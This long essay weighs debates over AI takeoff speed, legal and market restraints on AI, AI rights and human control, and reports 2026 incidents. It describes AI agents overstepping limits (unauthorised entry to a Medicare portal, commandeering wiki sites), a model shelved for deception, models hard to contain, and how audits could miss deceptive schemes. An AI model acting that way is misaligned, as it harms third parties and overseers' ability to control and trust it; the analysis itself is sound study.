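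Hanson thinks such growth would still involve many parties, because new methods spread to other groups. Early humans gained a decisive lead over other species, which could neither copy them nor trade with them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he contrasts this with farming and industry, which other groups could copy or benefit from through trade. Europe led the Industrial Revolution but needed goods from elsewhere, so its inventions spread.

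Hanson also cites Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, however good the first ideas are. He expected AI to be similar, because he thinks the brain consists of many different parts and that improving one would not improve the rest much.

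Yudkowsky expected one system to leap ahead of all the others, an event the debaters called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying this would happen "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thinks farming is too modest a precedent and prefers the arrival of human brains. In his view, an AI could redesign the system that does the designing, whereas Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged.

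Hanson's precedents are less comforting than they sound, because farmers displaced foragers almost everywhere even though no single village of farmers conquered the world. Henrich mentions the Bantu expansion in Africa, which began about 5,000 years ago and eliminated many populations of hunter-gatherers. AI could spread just as widely, and people could lose their dominant position even if no single company or system came to rule the others.

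Hanson accepts this possibility. In a reply reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he argues that faster change makes conflict between generations more likely, whether the younger generation is human or machine. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says Hanson puts the chance of AI doom below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky puts it above 99 per cent. Another comment there notes that part of the gap comes from how they define doom, because Yudkowsky would count some futures as doom that Hanson would welcome.

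### Who was closer by 2026?

The spread of AI so far looks more like Hanson's prediction. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and none owns most of the world's computing power. When AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, two rival companies had results in the same month. Ideas leak, as Hanson expected, and the dispute over who first had the method for the Navier–Stokes problem is partly about a leak. AI has also improved over years, with enormous spending on chips, and no system has become far more capable than the rest within weeks.

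Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on how general the systems would be. The same model can write software, prove theorems and argue about politics, and its makers did not have to design a separate part for each task. Hanson also expected software copies of human brains to come first, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual change.

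The central disagreement remains open. Yudkowsky predicted a leap "at some point", so its absence so far is only weak evidence against him. The world economy has not begun to double every few months either.

Hanson's growth figures may help Yudkowsky's case. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a group six months ahead of its rivals is only about 2 per cent larger. If the economy doubled every three months, the same lead would make it four times as large. Rivals that take a short time to copy the leader therefore fall much further behind when growth is faster. One useful test over the next few years is whether the gap between the best and second-best developer widens as AI does more of the research, or whether leaks keep closing it.

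### Choosing the cases before knowing who won

The winners in these cases obeyed the same physics as the losers and often had the same kind of brain. Even one such case refutes the claim that shared limits keep the existing rulers in charge. Estimating how often newcomers win would take many more cases, and writers usually choose cases for their dramatic outcomes.

Kokotajlo made some effort to avoid this. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted he would find a third conqueror from the same period, and he found Afonso after a short search. But all three came from neighbouring kingdoms within thirty years, so they are closer to one case than to three. He also says perhaps a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force against Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and four survived.

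A fairer test would list every state that European ships reached between about 1480 and 1550 and record what happened to each. The list would include the Aztecs and Incas, but also China, whose fleet drove off the Portuguese in 1521, and the West African kingdom of Benin, which stayed independent until 1897. It would also include Aden, a port near the entrance to the Red Sea, which Afonso de Albuquerque failed to take. Even this list would give the odds only for human invaders, who needed food, grew old and wanted living subjects to tax.

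The people and animals who lost in these cases had also done nothing to create their rivals. Apes did not design humans, and the Aztecs could not study the Spaniards before they landed. AI developers choose what to build, can study a system before they release it, and can decide not to release it.

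## Do laws, markets and institutions bind AI as they bind people?

AI developers have to keep customers and compete with rivals, and courts can make them pay for damage. Hanson expects these pressures to restrain AI much as they restrain companies. If he is right, people have some protection even against machines more capable than themselves, because every agent acts among other agents, laws and markets (premise 2).

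### Lawful capitalism

In his Quillette essay, Hanson describes the most likely future as "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AI systems and the best system in each field has close rivals. A company whose AI cheats or injures people loses customers and may have to compensate the victims, so it has good reason to test the system in unusual situations and watch for deception. Hanson thinks most of the harm from a misaligned AI would fall on its maker and its customers. He expects the worst failures to resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which seldom endanger the rest of the world. Where outsiders could suffer more than the company, he would extend liability law and perhaps make developers buy insurance.

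Liability is a weaker incentive once the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one in a thousand risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It will therefore spend far too little on safety. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay $100 trillion, which is most of the world's annual output. Courts could make companies pay for taking risks before a disaster happens by awarding much higher damages for near misses, but this works only if somebody finds out about the near misses.

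Hanson does not think AI needs to share human values. In his blog post *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between strangers who want different things. Each side only has to know what behaviour to expect and speak a language the other can translate. This approach is attractive because nobody can reliably give an AI the right aims.

### Companies as a precedent

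Large companies can do things that no individual could, and they pursue profit whether or not this suits everyone else. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts took the usual argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaced "AI system" with "corporation". The conclusion then becomes that companies will take control of the future, yet people don't generally regard companies as a threat to human survival. Grace concludes that the original argument must leave something out. Companies may be safe because they consist of humans, or because they are not clever or single-minded enough to be dangerous, but then people who make the argument have to explain why AI is different.

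The most important legal difference between companies and AI is that companies consist of humans. Courts can't imprison a company, so the law works largely through its people. Directors fear prosecution, and employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to the police. A company that planned a massacre would need many people to go along with it. As a company replaces more of its staff with AI, fewer people can refuse.

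Companies have also been much more dangerous where the law was weak. By 1803 the East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The British Parliament always had legal power over the company, and ended its rule in 1858 after a huge rebellion. But the Indians it taxed could not enforce the law against it, so the law did not serve them.

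### When AIs hold most of the force

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, that Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will keep protecting humans if AIs have most of the hard power (the means of using force). A burglar fears the police because they can overpower him. If AI systems ran the police and the army, people would keep their houses only as long as those systems were willing to defend them.

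Hanson considers what he calls a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes everyone else's property. He argues that such a revolution is possible without AI too. Working adults could kill all the retired people today and take their savings, but they don't. One reason is that anyone who starts such a revolution shows that property can be seized, and then has to fear becoming the victim of a second one.

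The comparison with retired people leaves out much of what protects them, which is that workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI will never become human, so it has no such reason to want humans to be safe. The argument from fear of a second revolution is better, but it works only if the winners cannot treat the losers' property differently from their own. Winners have often done this, as when settlers in North America took land from native peoples for centuries while their courts protected the settlers' titles.

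As a partial answer, Hanson recommends in his blog post that people and AIs live among each other and settle disputes through the same institutions, with as few formal differences between the two groups as possible. Alliances would then tend to include both, and an attack on human property would also threaten many AIs.

A comment on Carlsmith's essay also defends Hanson, arguing that clever people could in principle join forces and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as one side, and AIs may not either. Someone else replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned, and that otherwise the outcome may look much the same to humans as if the AIs had united. The American example supports the reply, since Britain, France and Spain fought each other repeatedly and native peoples lost land to all three.

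### Which penalties reach a machine?

People mostly obey the law because they fear punishment, want others to trust them, and depend on other people for nearly everything. These pressures would affect an AI very differently.

Punishment deters only if it leaves the offender worse off than obedience would. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that a misaligned AI would have little to lose. A company would want to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. If an AI expected a 95 per cent chance of being shut down even if it behaved well, committing a crime that made shutdown certain would add only five percentage points to that risk. Threats will not affect an AI that has no aims beyond its current task, so its developer has to change the system itself.

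Copying an AI makes it both easier and harder to punish. A developer can switch off every copy on its own servers at once, which gives it far more power over them than a government has over any group of people. But if one copy has escaped to computers the developer doesn't control, punishing the others does not stop it.

Reputation could restrain the copies of a commercial model more than it restrains people. When one copy cheats a customer, buyers have reason to distrust every copy, and the developer loses business. But an escaped copy can hide its reputation by opening an account under another name, as human fraudsters do.

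For now, AI's dependence on people is probably the most effective restraint, since people own the chips and run the power stations. Grace imagines a future in which many AIs want power but get little of it, because they cannot own property or vote and nearly everyone distrusts them. The restraint would weaken as robots spread, or if people came to rely on AI so heavily that refusing to deal with it hurt them more than it hurt the AI.

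### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein would give advanced AIs some of the legal rights that companies have. An AI could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged it. They propose this to keep humans safe, whether or not AIs have feelings.

They start with a simple game in which humans and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack. The numbers stand for how much each side gains:

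| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each gain more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, when keeping the peace would have given them 3,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A contract to keep the peace would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

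Courts can enforce small bargains, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking, so a patient player prefers to keep trading.

This result depends heavily on patience. Suppose each trade is worth only a fraction d as much to a player as the one before, because it lies further in the future. An endless series of trades is then worth

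3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d),

which exceeds 5,000 only if d is greater than 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3 per cent. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that peace took more trades to pay off, but beyond these limits no number of trades is enough. Their payoffs are only illustrative, so the real limits could be very different. An AI that expected humans to cancel its rights within a few years would discount future trade steeply.

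Even when both sides are patient, each should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think passing a law on AI rights would help, because it would be a public sign that humans intended to trade.

They also point out that war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than that. But the same reasoning is much less reassuring when the sides are unequal. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 per cent of resources, it could expect about 94 per cent from fighting. A peace that satisfied it would leave humans with no more than 6 per cent. People might live well on that share in a rich enough world, but they would no longer be dominant.

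Rights would also let AIs grow rich and buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore refuse AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private, and would impose duties on them. An AI might have to record how it used its computing power, for example, and could lose money or the right to trade if it broke the rules. Ordinary damages would be too low for an AI that had secretly improved itself, since it might not have hurt anyone yet. The penalty should reflect how much closer the AI had come to being ungovernable.

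They conclude that rights are more likely to prevent a conflict than to cause one. They reason that an AI that could threaten people, but not easily defeat them, would almost certainly attack if it had no rights. The conclusion depends on this assumption. If developers could control such a system by other means, giving it property would only add a danger.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as one AI when a thousand copies share the same parameters, a practical problem that Salib discusses in the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025). If each copy counts as a separate owner, a fine on one may not deter the rest, but if they all count as one owner, a single copy's crime could bankrupt the others, which did nothing wrong.

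Hanson also favours leaving AIs free if they might resent being owned, and thinks this would cost little. Because AIs are easy to copy, he expects competition to push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. This is in tension with Salib and Goldstein's plan, since an AI that earns only its running costs has little that a court could take away.

### What people would have to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something that AIs want. Economists' standard argument, based on comparative advantage, is that people could still have something to offer even once AIs are better than them at every job.

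Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 100 designs or 50 repairs, and a person can do either one design or two repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two designs for every repair, while the person gives up only half a design. So the person should do repairs. If ten people switch from designing to repairing for an hour, they do 10 fewer designs and 20 more repairs. Those repairs save the AI 24 minutes, in which it can do 40 designs.

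Comparative advantage shows which job the person should do, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $10 an hour, repairs cost $10 ÷ 50, or $0.20 each, and no customer will pay a person more. At two repairs an hour, the person earns at most $0.40. Designing would pay only $0.10, so repairs are still the better choice. In general,

highest human wage = price of an hour of AI time × (person's output ÷ AI's output).

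If the cheapest food and shelter cost $10 a day, a person earning 40 cents an hour would have to work 25 hours a day to afford them. AI might make both cheaper, but they require land and energy, which the owners of AI systems may also be bidding for.

Something like this happened to horses. *Seek Peace, Not Values* observes that when cars arrived, most horses could not earn their keep. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and only 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but too few of those jobs paid enough to cover their feed.

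#### If computing power is scarce

Salib and Goldstein take their defence of human wages from the economist Noah Smith. The $0.40 wage assumes that anyone can get more AI time at $10 an hour. If chips are scarce, people will bid up the price of AI time until it matches the value of the best work an AI can do. Suppose a design is worth $50. An hour of AI time then produces $5,000 worth of designs, and nobody will spend it on repairs worth less than $100 each. A person can charge almost that much:

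| Price of an hour of AI time | Cost of a repair by AI | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| $500 | $10 | $20 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $200 |

On this view, better AI can actually raise human wages, because an hour of its time becomes too valuable to waste on repairs.

Such prices would not last, however, if more chips could be made. Anyone who could supply AI time for $10 an hour and sell it for $5,000 would build as many data centres as possible. The price would fall, and human wages would fall with it. Having many new designs would also make each one less valuable. Salib and Goldstein try to avoid this second problem by imagining an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as it can. Since there are infinitely many, it always has a use for more computing power. But even endless demand would keep the price high only if supply could not catch up.

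Whether an AI has reason to hire people also depends on what is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, so a shortage of chips gives an AI a reason to hire them. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve. A human body uses about 100 watts in food alone, before counting the energy needed to grow it. By the earlier estimate, a million of OpenAI's digital workers would draw 75 megawatts, or about 75 watts each. Those workers cannot yet do everything a person can, but hiring people is clearly not a good way to save energy.

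Since chips run on electricity, energy could become scarce instead of chips as factories catch up with demand. High wages are therefore plausible during a period of rapid growth, but much less certain afterwards.

#### Living on property

Hanson divides the future population into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else. The owners would do well, but nearly everyone today belongs to the last group and could lose most of their wealth in a sudden transition. Rather than relying on wages, he suggests insurance that pays out if AI takes most jobs. The insurance would be backed by a worldwide portfolio of assets such as hardware, energy and land. A government could tax local AI businesses instead, but he fears that those businesses may be concentrated in a few countries.

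A person with such a policy could live comfortably without any useful skill. But the plan requires courts to keep enforcing human claims after humans have stopped contributing much, which is the situation that worries Carlsmith. Salib and Goldstein's trade argument would no longer help, because an AI gains nothing by trading with people who only collect rent. It would have a reason to keep paying them only if it would lose more by fighting them than by paying the rent.

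### Building the law into the system

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues propose training AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the user asks them to. Salib and Goldstein contrast this with their own proposal, which relies on outside incentives such as fines.

Training AI to follow the law has a large advantage, because every copy of the AI inherits that training, including copies that no court can find. It also protects people from others who would use AI to break the law. A government official who wants to do something illegal currently needs help from staff, and some of them may refuse. Replacing those staff with AI agents that obey every order would remove that check. Agents trained to follow the law would restore it by refusing illegal orders.

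The proposal also gives developers a clearer target than human values in general, because legislatures have written the laws down and current models can read them. Developers would still have to make sure that a system follows the law even when no one is watching. Laws also have gaps and differ from country to country, and an AI that followed every law could still lobby for new ones that suited it.

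### Broken rules in 2026

AI agents broke several real rules in 2026. In the best-documented case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

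OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. They told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. That was 84 days after the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The government was also slow. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, first saw the email a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

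OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. It also said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider making companies report such incidents within a fixed time.

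It is hard to say who committed an offence. Hacking laws usually require a person who meant to get into a system without permission. The agent is not a person in law, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Australia is therefore considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia and Britain already have such offences for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it took proper steps to prevent this, and prosecutors need not prove that any director knew.

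The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, but this created no new legal duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Ministers also plan a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation due in 2027 (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

The Medicare breach is one of at least two such incidents. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites, which anyone can edit, and used them as message boards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the admission followed the news agency's own report about a German site. OpenAI also said that such incidents called for more transparency.

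Anthropic has had similar trouble. After the Medicare breach, both companies revealed comparable incidents outside Australia, according to PM&C. It expects more such incidents and says even the developers do not yet know the full extent of the risks.

These cases partly support Hanson. OpenAI had to answer publicly for what its agent did, and it apologised within three weeks of reporting the breach. The agent was trying to finish a research task and does not seem to have had its own plan against people. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency.

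The cases fit less well with Hanson's view that a developer and its customers bear most of the cost of a misbehaving AI. The Medicare portal and the wiki sites belonged to neither. Hanson also expects developers to monitor their systems closely because they are liable for the damage, yet OpenAI took nearly two months to notice that its agent had entered a government system. Services Australia had not noticed at all, so the authorities could act only because OpenAI searched its records and reported itself. Australia's proposed reporting rules would make such a report compulsory but would still depend on the developer to find the breach.

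## Can humans stay in charge of systems that outperform them?

People often control others who are better at a job than they are. An investor who knows little about shares can hire a fund manager and still control her savings. A separate bank usually holds the money, an outside auditor checks the accounts, and she can take her savings elsewhere. None of this requires her to understand the manager's trades. Bernard Madoff's clients lost billions of dollars because they lacked these protections. His own firm held their money, a tiny accounting practice approved the books, and the steady profits he reported gave clients little reason to leave.

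So premise 4, that people will keep control of AI as they have of other fast and large things, can be true even if people can't match AI's abilities. But similar protections must work on AI even when people can't judge its work for themselves.

### Keeping capability from becoming power

Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent loss of control by keeping capable AI systems from gaining power. A system could then be extremely capable and still lack the means to do great harm. In their guide, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

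"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, borrows most of its methods for controlling AI from other kinds of engineering. An organisation can restrict a system's access to what its task requires, audit the system before and during use, and make important actions reversible. It can also install fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state without waiting for a person.

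Fail-safes help people control machines that act faster than they can. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far, to give people time to think. But a circuit breaker needs a clear warning sign, such as a falling price, and an AI that gives a minister subtly bad advice might not produce one.

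Audits work better against long schemes than against single acts. Suppose auditors check a random share f of an AI's actions and recognise a harmful one with probability d. If a scheme takes k harmful actions, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ.

Auditors who check 1 per cent of actions and recognise half of the harmful ones they check have a 39 per cent chance of catching a scheme of 100 harmful actions. Their chance of catching a single harmful action is only 0.5 per cent, so access limits have to ensure that no single action can do irreparable damage. Audits also weaken as the AI outperforms the auditors. If they recognise only one harmful action in 20, their chance of catching the 100-action scheme falls to about 5 per cent.

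Narayanan and Kapoor would use AI to help the auditors, for example by having simpler and more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. They also point out that people can examine the inside of a system they are checking, an advantage no employer has over an employee.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never get more important work. But a deceptive system could pass such trials by behaving well until it had more power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to improve detection too.

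Their optimism depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. They say control would be even easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, but that is harder to assume now that AI has beaten professional persuaders.

### Does the market reward control?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that businesses will keep people in control mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

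Car crashes are easy to see, and investigators can usually find out whose car caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media turned out differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation systems do, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on such systems more. AI agents will probably produce both obvious failures and ones that are hard to detect. A customer will soon notice if an agent books the wrong flight, but may never notice that years of its advice favoured the company that made it.

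Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation where markets fail. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers competed by cutting corners on safety until governments made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries, because a government that allows unsafe AI will mostly hurt its own people. They compare this to nuclear power, where fear of accidents led to a public backlash in many countries and no international race followed.

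But countries raced to build nuclear weapons, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. That exclusion leaves a large gap in the case for human control, because a general who fears a faster enemy has more reason than any company to let machines decide.

### How much protection comes from slow adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

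Organisations have good reason to be slow to adopt AI. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having made the diagnosis first.

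Even popular tools can have a small effect at first. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until about 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

Slow adoption gives people time to notice mistakes and write rules, but it does not determine who is in control once adoption is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators might intervene too late if adoption became very rapid, and recommend tracking its speed.

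### Handing over power to keep up

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people who give AI more control will outcompete those who give it less. AI could end up in charge even if nobody wants that, as long as each company or official fears losing to a competitor that delegates more.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this argument. They don't want people to approve every action an AI takes, partly because a company that required this would lose to one with a less safe system. Audits and access limits still burden a company, though less than constant approval does.

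How far a cautious company falls behind its competitors depends on whether caution slows its growth permanently. Imagine two companies of equal size in a very fast-growing economy. The first lets its AI act freely and doubles every year. The second keeps people in control and so doubles only every 15 months. After ten years the first company is four times as large as the second, and after twenty years it is 16 times as large.

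Suppose instead that the second company spends three months making its AI trustworthy and then grows as fast as its rival. The rival stays about 19 per cent larger, a gap the careful company can probably survive. Research that replaces permanently slower growth with a single delay would therefore do a great deal to keep people in charge.

A law that made both companies accept the same controls would also remove the disadvantage. Countries have no government above them to pass such a law, so they would need a treaty, and each would need a way to check that the others were keeping it.

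### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures have kept serving human interests only because they need people to take part.

Employers pay people because they need workers. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them healthy and willing to cooperate. Culture depends on people too, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it will struggle to spread.

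If AI could do all of this work better and more cheaply, employers could stop paying people and governments could pay less attention to their complaints. AI systems could also write most books and news, perhaps much of it for other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues add that each change makes the others harder to resist. People might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but the companies that gain from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state.

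Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, because a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries per person in Africa, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government continued to serve the public as the country grew rich. Institutions that people firmly control may therefore survive when the state needs those people less. But Norway still needed people to run its schools, courts and army, and no country has tested what happens when a state needs people for almost nothing.

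*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the process could start while people still have their jobs. Before workers compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with colleagues who use AI. If those colleagues get more done but let the AI's judgements replace their own, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting what any person values.

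### Would the owners still be in charge?

The blog essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people will still own the AI systems. If the systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may keep those low, as Hanson also expects, and governments could tax them heavily. The essay therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

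This is a strong objection to the idea that every human would lose power. The heads of a few governments and AI companies would have the means and motive to protect their positions, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of any threat. But everyone else could still lose power. If a few dozen people and their machines decided everything, humans would rule the Earth only in a narrow sense.

Owning something is also different from controlling it. Millions of people own shares through pension funds without voting on how a company is run. If AI managers made every business decision, the owners might receive the profits but have no idea what their companies were doing. Their control would depend on the managers being honest, so the objection holds only if alignment is largely solved.

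The same essay describes how owners could lose power without noticing. Companies might sell assistants that flatter users and play down distant risks, because customers prefer them. People with more truthful assistants would give similar warnings to everyone else, who would take them as an insult.

Another objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) complains that stories of gradual decline show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but in his view they leave out the reactions that would slow the process. People form movements, and technologies can face a backlash, as nuclear power did.

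He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but he also lists attachment to AI and lock-in (dependence on earlier choices) among the forces that will shape events. Both could weaken the opposition. People who rely on an AI for income or friendship may defend it. A backlash can also start before people lose any real influence. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of very powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself.

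A gradual change at least gives people time to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. So the warning sign is a decision that people can no longer reverse, even if they still have the legal authority to.

### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a company gave up a product that it could not control well enough. But the pause was short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

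The American government has also shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

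Those models could be withdrawn because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. No government could have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

AI's effect on jobs was still modest in the spring. In May, Thompson observed that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

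Employment figures are a poor measure of control, because a radiologist who accepts almost everything an AI recommends still counts as employed. To measure control, researchers would have to record how often people overrule AI and whether they are right when they do.

### Delegation in 2026

People have been much quicker to adopt personal agents. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The company launched them in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had signed up for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

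That is nearly 3 per cent of the population of the two countries. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that setting up an account is not the same as using it for important decisions. But they also advise giving a system only the access its task requires. These agents fit badly with that advice, because an agent that may have to do anything for its owner is most useful when it can access everything.

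Some of the most worrying evidence comes from inside AI companies. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

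The report's "many" could mean a small share of the staff, and the most worried people have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But the report weakens the idea that risk comes mainly from deployment, because a developer that uses a model for its own research has already given it work and access. Keeping a model inside the company protects customers from its mistakes, but not the company's own systems. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

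### A network with nobody defending it

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest test of whether AI can break into computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

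Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median cost per run was $168, so a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

Progress had been very fast. AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

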